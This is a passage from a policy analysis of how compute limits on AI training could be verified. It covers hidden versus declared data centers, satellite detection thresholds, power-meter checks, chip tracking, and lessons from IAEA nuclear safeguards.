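The premise that monitoring reaches only known sites holds for equipment such as power meters and cameras, which must be installed at a site, but it holds less well for monitoring that relies on people. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to verify compliance. Three use either security features in the chips or devices attached to the chips. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which can also reveal unknown sites.

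Secrecy is harder when many people are involved. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini, models from 2023 and 2024, list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs work, because that depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people may know enough to report a violation.

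Existing proposals give more attention to known sites than to hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, which contain 34 kinds of measure. Fifteen are for keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, 11 are for controlling new chips, and eight are for finding hidden capacity. These counts suggest where researchers have put their effort, but they don't show how well the measures work.

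### Where a violator would go

Baker and colleagues assume that a rational violator looks for the route where detection is least likely, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that route.

Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of detecting undeclared use at a known site and a 50% chance of finding an unknown site. A violator who wants only to avoid being caught will use a known site, so inspectors catch 30% of violations. If better monitoring raises the chance of detection at known sites to 90%, the violator will move to an unknown site, and the overall detection rate will rise only to 50%. Further spending on monitoring known sites would not increase that rate.

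The preference for unknown sites therefore results from good monitoring elsewhere. Where monitoring is poor, a violator may do better to stay in a declared data center, which already has power, chips and staff. A second data center is also very expensive, and Baker and colleagues note that a violator might accept a higher risk of detection on one route if the alternative were expensive enough.

This makes it hard to forecast what a new register would miss. Most nonfilers on older registers seem to have been small and unaware of the rule. An estimator who assumed the same of AI data centers could be right until the limit took effect and badly wrong afterward, because the limit gives some operators a reason not to register.

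Capacity can also be missing from a register for nonrandom reasons when no one plans to break a limit. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that governments may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centers and may not want them tracked at all. Those sites could be large, and sending reminder letters would not get them registered.

### How large a site could stay unknown

Large sites are the most dangerous and also the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues judged how hard it would be to locate data centers of different sizes. The times in this table are based on their figure for 16 H100s and assume that larger clusters are equally efficient, so the times for the largest sites are somewhat too short.

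| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 4 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Possibly quite difficult |

The premise that one unknown site can break the limit is much stronger when the limit is low. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is enough to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can say with confidence that searchers would find it. To break a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year, a single site would need more than 30,000 H100-equivalents, and searchers would have a good chance of finding a site that large.

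Koopmanschap and Barten reach the same conclusion by dividing enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden capacity. The first two deal with chips one at a time, so they get more expensive as the limit falls but remain possible. Finding hidden capacity becomes impossible because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this task is most likely to fail first.

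Compute limits would probably have to fall over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability drops by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep prohibiting the same capability, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to come down to 10^24 in about six years at the slowest of those rates, and in less than two years at the fastest.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. That threshold applies when nobody is trying to hide the site. They consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide deliberately, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

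The 10 MW figure rests on one small study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. An automated classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the study can't show whether the classifier would find them. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, since a method that finds half of them would miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect.

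Converting megawatts to chips adds more uncertainty. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100-equivalents need 150 to 200 MW, so 10 MW would power only 5,000 to 6,700 of them. But computing per watt is growing 1.6-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI figure cited by Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If that continues, 10 MW will power about four times as much computing after three years. A satellite search with the same detection limit in megawatts would then miss sites with roughly 20,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents.

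The number of places to check also grows quickly as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An international inspectorate could plausibly visit every site in the first group but could not visit every site in the second. These figures count only buildings that someone has already identified as data centers.

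Teague and colleagues examined whether underwater data centers could be used to evade a treaty, as other researchers had suggested. They judged this route comparatively unlikely, though the risk isn't zero.

A register can cover most AI compute and still miss enough to break a low limit. Barnett notes that a few large data centers hold most AI compute, but that the absolute quantity outside them can still be enough to undermine a limit. If a register covered 99% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, it would miss 202,000, enough for two sites of 100,000 each.

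### Whether inspectors can correct errors at known sites

An inspector with access to a building can count the chips in it, compare their serial numbers with the declaration and have the operator correct any mistake. The premise that errors at known sites can be corrected is therefore sound for false statements of capacity, but much less so for undeclared use.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing inspectors could fail to rule out with a power meter if the operator was trying to mislead them, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they found that the fraction could be as high as 1.16 if inspectors had only the meter, which is more than the machine's entire declared capacity. A workload designed to defeat the meter hid at least 0.41. Under the strictest extra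 conditions they considered, including the ability to re-run declared work, the upper bound fell to 0.059.

These fractions matter because known sites can be very large. The five largest on Epoch AI's list average 880,000 H100-equivalents. If the fractions for A100s held for a whole site of that size, the amounts inspectors might miss would compare as follows.

| What inspectors might miss | H100-equivalents |
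|---|---|
| A deliberately hidden site | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Undeclared use of one very large site, with power meters only | At least 360,000 |
| Undeclared use of the same site, with the strictest extra checks | Up to 52,000 |

This comparison is rough because the range for hidden sites is a judgment about what nobody can rule out, while the other two rows come from scaling up laboratory measurements of individual chips. An operator who diverted 41% of a well-known data center would also have to keep a large staff and many customers from noticing. Even so, undeclared use of known sites could well be a larger gap than hidden sites until inspectors have much better tools than a power meter.

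Many of those tools don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both the security features inside chips and the devices attached to them until much more research is done. They say devices outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error. Small margins might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites. They assume that inspectors have continuous physical access and use cameras, measuring devices and re-runs of declared work. If doubts remain, the authorities can cut the power to the whole facility. Their conclusion that the search for hidden capacity would fail first depends on this assumption.

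Knowing where a site is gives governments a real advantage, because they can shut down only the sites they have found. But Barnett describes shutdown as a last resort that would eliminate the economic benefit of running existing AI systems. Governments would be reluctant to close a major data center without evidence of a violation, and a weak monitoring system fails to provide that evidence, so a violation could continue even at a known site.

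Undeclared facilities seem to be a greater danger than inaccurate declarations once inspectors can verify both the number of chips at known sites and what the chips are doing. If inspectors can verify only the number, this is doubtful.

### Large companies and careless ones

Concentrated ownership is another reason for doubt. According to Epoch AI, five companies owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. By the end of 2025, 20.2 million H100-equivalents had been sold, so the five owned an average of 2.9 million each. A company with that average holding would omit about 100,000 H100-equivalents if it understated its total by 3.5%. If it understated its total by 20%, it would omit nearly as much as six undeclared sites with 100,000 each.

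A large company would struggle to sustain a false report of that size for years, because its suppliers record what they sell to it and its accounts show what it spends. A regulator who knows how many chips the company bought can ask where each one is. An unknown owner is harder to investigate because the regulator doesn't know whom to ask.

But a known company could also own an undeclared site. In early 2026, at least half of the world's AI compute had a named owner but no address on Epoch AI's list, so the largest undeclared facility may well belong to a company that files a declaration every year.

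Other companies will fail to file because they don't know about the rule or misunderstand the threshold. In the EU's register of data centers, between half and three-quarters of those required to file apparently had not, and nothing suggests that most of them were hiding. If many sites are missing from a domestic AI register in its first years, poor publicity and confusing forms will probably account for more of them than secret training runs.

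### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement should focus on tracking chips, for three reasons. The first is that searchers can't reliably find every data center that matters. A developer can spread one training run across several sites, as Google did with its first Gemini models, so fairly small sites can contribute to a violation. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW of power, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they consider that too little to stand out.

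They also argue that most data centers are irrelevant. In 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI work. If a rule covered every building above 5 MW, inspectors would have to visit hundreds or thousands of sites with no AI chips, some of which run classified government networks.

Finally, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories necessary for making AI chips. Inspectors can monitor what leaves those factories more easily than they can search a country for an undeclared facility.

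If chips are tracked, a regulator looking for an undeclared site can start with a buyer who can't explain where their chips went, which is much easier than searching for a site that appears on no list.

This works only for chips that someone has tracked since they left the factory. Barnett considers new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold before tracking began will be 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Their number will hardly fall in that time, because most last three to six years. They will also become more useful to a violator as training becomes more efficient. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, 100,000 old chips could do after two years what would have taken 900,000 at the start. A tracking system could therefore cover a larger share of chips every year without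 reducing the danger from those it missed.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful. If tracking of new chips works, they conclude, a search for hidden capacity is needed only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach hidden sites afterward. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty takes this approach. It gives each country 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. The country must then update it at least every 90 days.

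Support for tracking chips is less broad than it looks from the number of papers. Barnett, Scher and Thiergart have all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, and Barnett also helped write the draft treaty. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction, so they don't treat the two as alternatives.

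### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries keep nuclear material out of weapons, has faced this problem. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, inspectors spent the first 20 years of comprehensive safeguards mainly checking declared material at declared facilities. They looked for undeclared production at those facilities, particularly at research reactors, but did not try to find out whether a country had undeclared material elsewhere.

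The weakness of this approach became clear in 1991, when inspections under a UN Security Council resolution after the Gulf War revealed that Iraq had not declared significant activities that supported a nuclear weapons program, according to VCDNP (2023), a nonproliferation research center in Vienna. An account in the IAEA's bulletin says the press had speculated for years, but there was no hard information. The little information inspectors had came from national governments.

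The IAEA responded with a reform called Programme 93+2, which it says was meant to let inspectors address the completeness of a country's declarations as well as their correctness. According to PNNL, a US government laboratory, the agency could adopt some of the new measures under its existing powers but needed a new legal agreement for others. The IAEA's board approved the model for that agreement, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. The IAEA has since defined safeguards as verifying both the correctness and the completeness of declarations.

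*INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a history of the standard safeguards agreement, reports that the IAEA's decisions in 1992 reaffirmed an original intent to cover undeclared material as well as the correctness of declarations. The obligation had existed on paper for two decades, but inspectors had neither the access nor the methods to check whether states had declared everything. A law that requires every AI data center to register could likewise leave inspectors unable to check for unregistered ones.

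The reform also made the agency's conclusions more precise. For the 78 countries that had safeguards agreements but had not brought the Additional Protocol into force, the IAEA concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful use, according to its statement for 2006, reproduced by the Acronym Institute. A regulator of AI compute could likewise report separately on whether the declarations it checked were accurate and whether its search for undeclared sites found any.

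The new measures did not quickly solve the problem of hidden facilities. In 2003, six years after the board approved the protocol, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had secretly developed the basis for enriching uranium on an industrial scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reports that Iran had deceived the agency for 20 years. The IAEA's statement for 2006 still listed the completeness of Iran's declarations as unresolved.

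The nuclear precedent supports the claim that checking declared sites can miss the most important violation, but it is less useful as a guide to how an AI register would perform. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared facilities, far fewer than there are data centers. The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls by a factor of three every year, so AI inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb isn't shrinking in the same way. And the discoveries in Iraq followed a military defeat and a Security Council resolution, which gave inspectors access that few countries would grant voluntarily.

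Late discovery also does more harm with AI than with nuclear material. Inspectors in Iraq could still try to take control of the country's enriched uranium. The owner of a trained AI model can copy it, and Barnett notes that it could be impossible to prove to other countries that every copy is gone. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP in about four months, so a search for unknown sites that took a year would find the building after the model had been moved elsewhere.

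*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns against assuming that the politics of nuclear agreements carry over to AI. Some of those agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough equality, but countries that expect a lasting advantage from winning an AI race may not. Daley does accept one lesson from arms control, which is that governments, not engineers, decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

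Governments face a similar choice in setting the size of the smallest AI site that inspectors must be able to find. Researchers can estimate the chance of missing a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a government has to decide whether to accept that chance. More certainty usually requires more intrusive inspections, which can reveal commercial or military secrets and make other countries less willing to sign.

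### A domestic register and a treaty declaration

A government that runs a domestic register can demand sales records from chip distributors, question the technicians who build data centers and send the police if it suspects smuggling. Most nonfilers will have little reason to hide. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips under a treaty, but they think focusing on data centers may be enough for a domestic register.

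Under a treaty, the government files the declaration and may itself have something to hide. Scher and colleagues concede that a count of chips may not provide enough assurance if a country purposely undermines its own search. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country carries out the agreed measures, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's work.

An honest government has a problem too, because it must convince its rivals that it has no undeclared facilities. Barnett considers this particularly hard for military sites. If a government refuses to open one, its rivals can't easily tell whether it is protecting ordinary secrets or hiding an undeclared AI cluster.

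Domestic regulators can compare a register with building permits or electricity records, but in a treaty dispute, the government under suspicion controls all of those records. It could keep a site out of every one, so capture–recapture would give too low an estimate. The second list has to come from sources outside the country, such as satellite images, foreign chip makers' sales records or another government's intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own work.

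A coverage rate from one setting doesn't apply to the other. If a cooperative country found that 95% of its AI data centers had registered, and that the rest belonged to small firms that had missed the deadline, this would be reassuring about its own companies but would not be evidence about a country whose government had decided to leave a site out.
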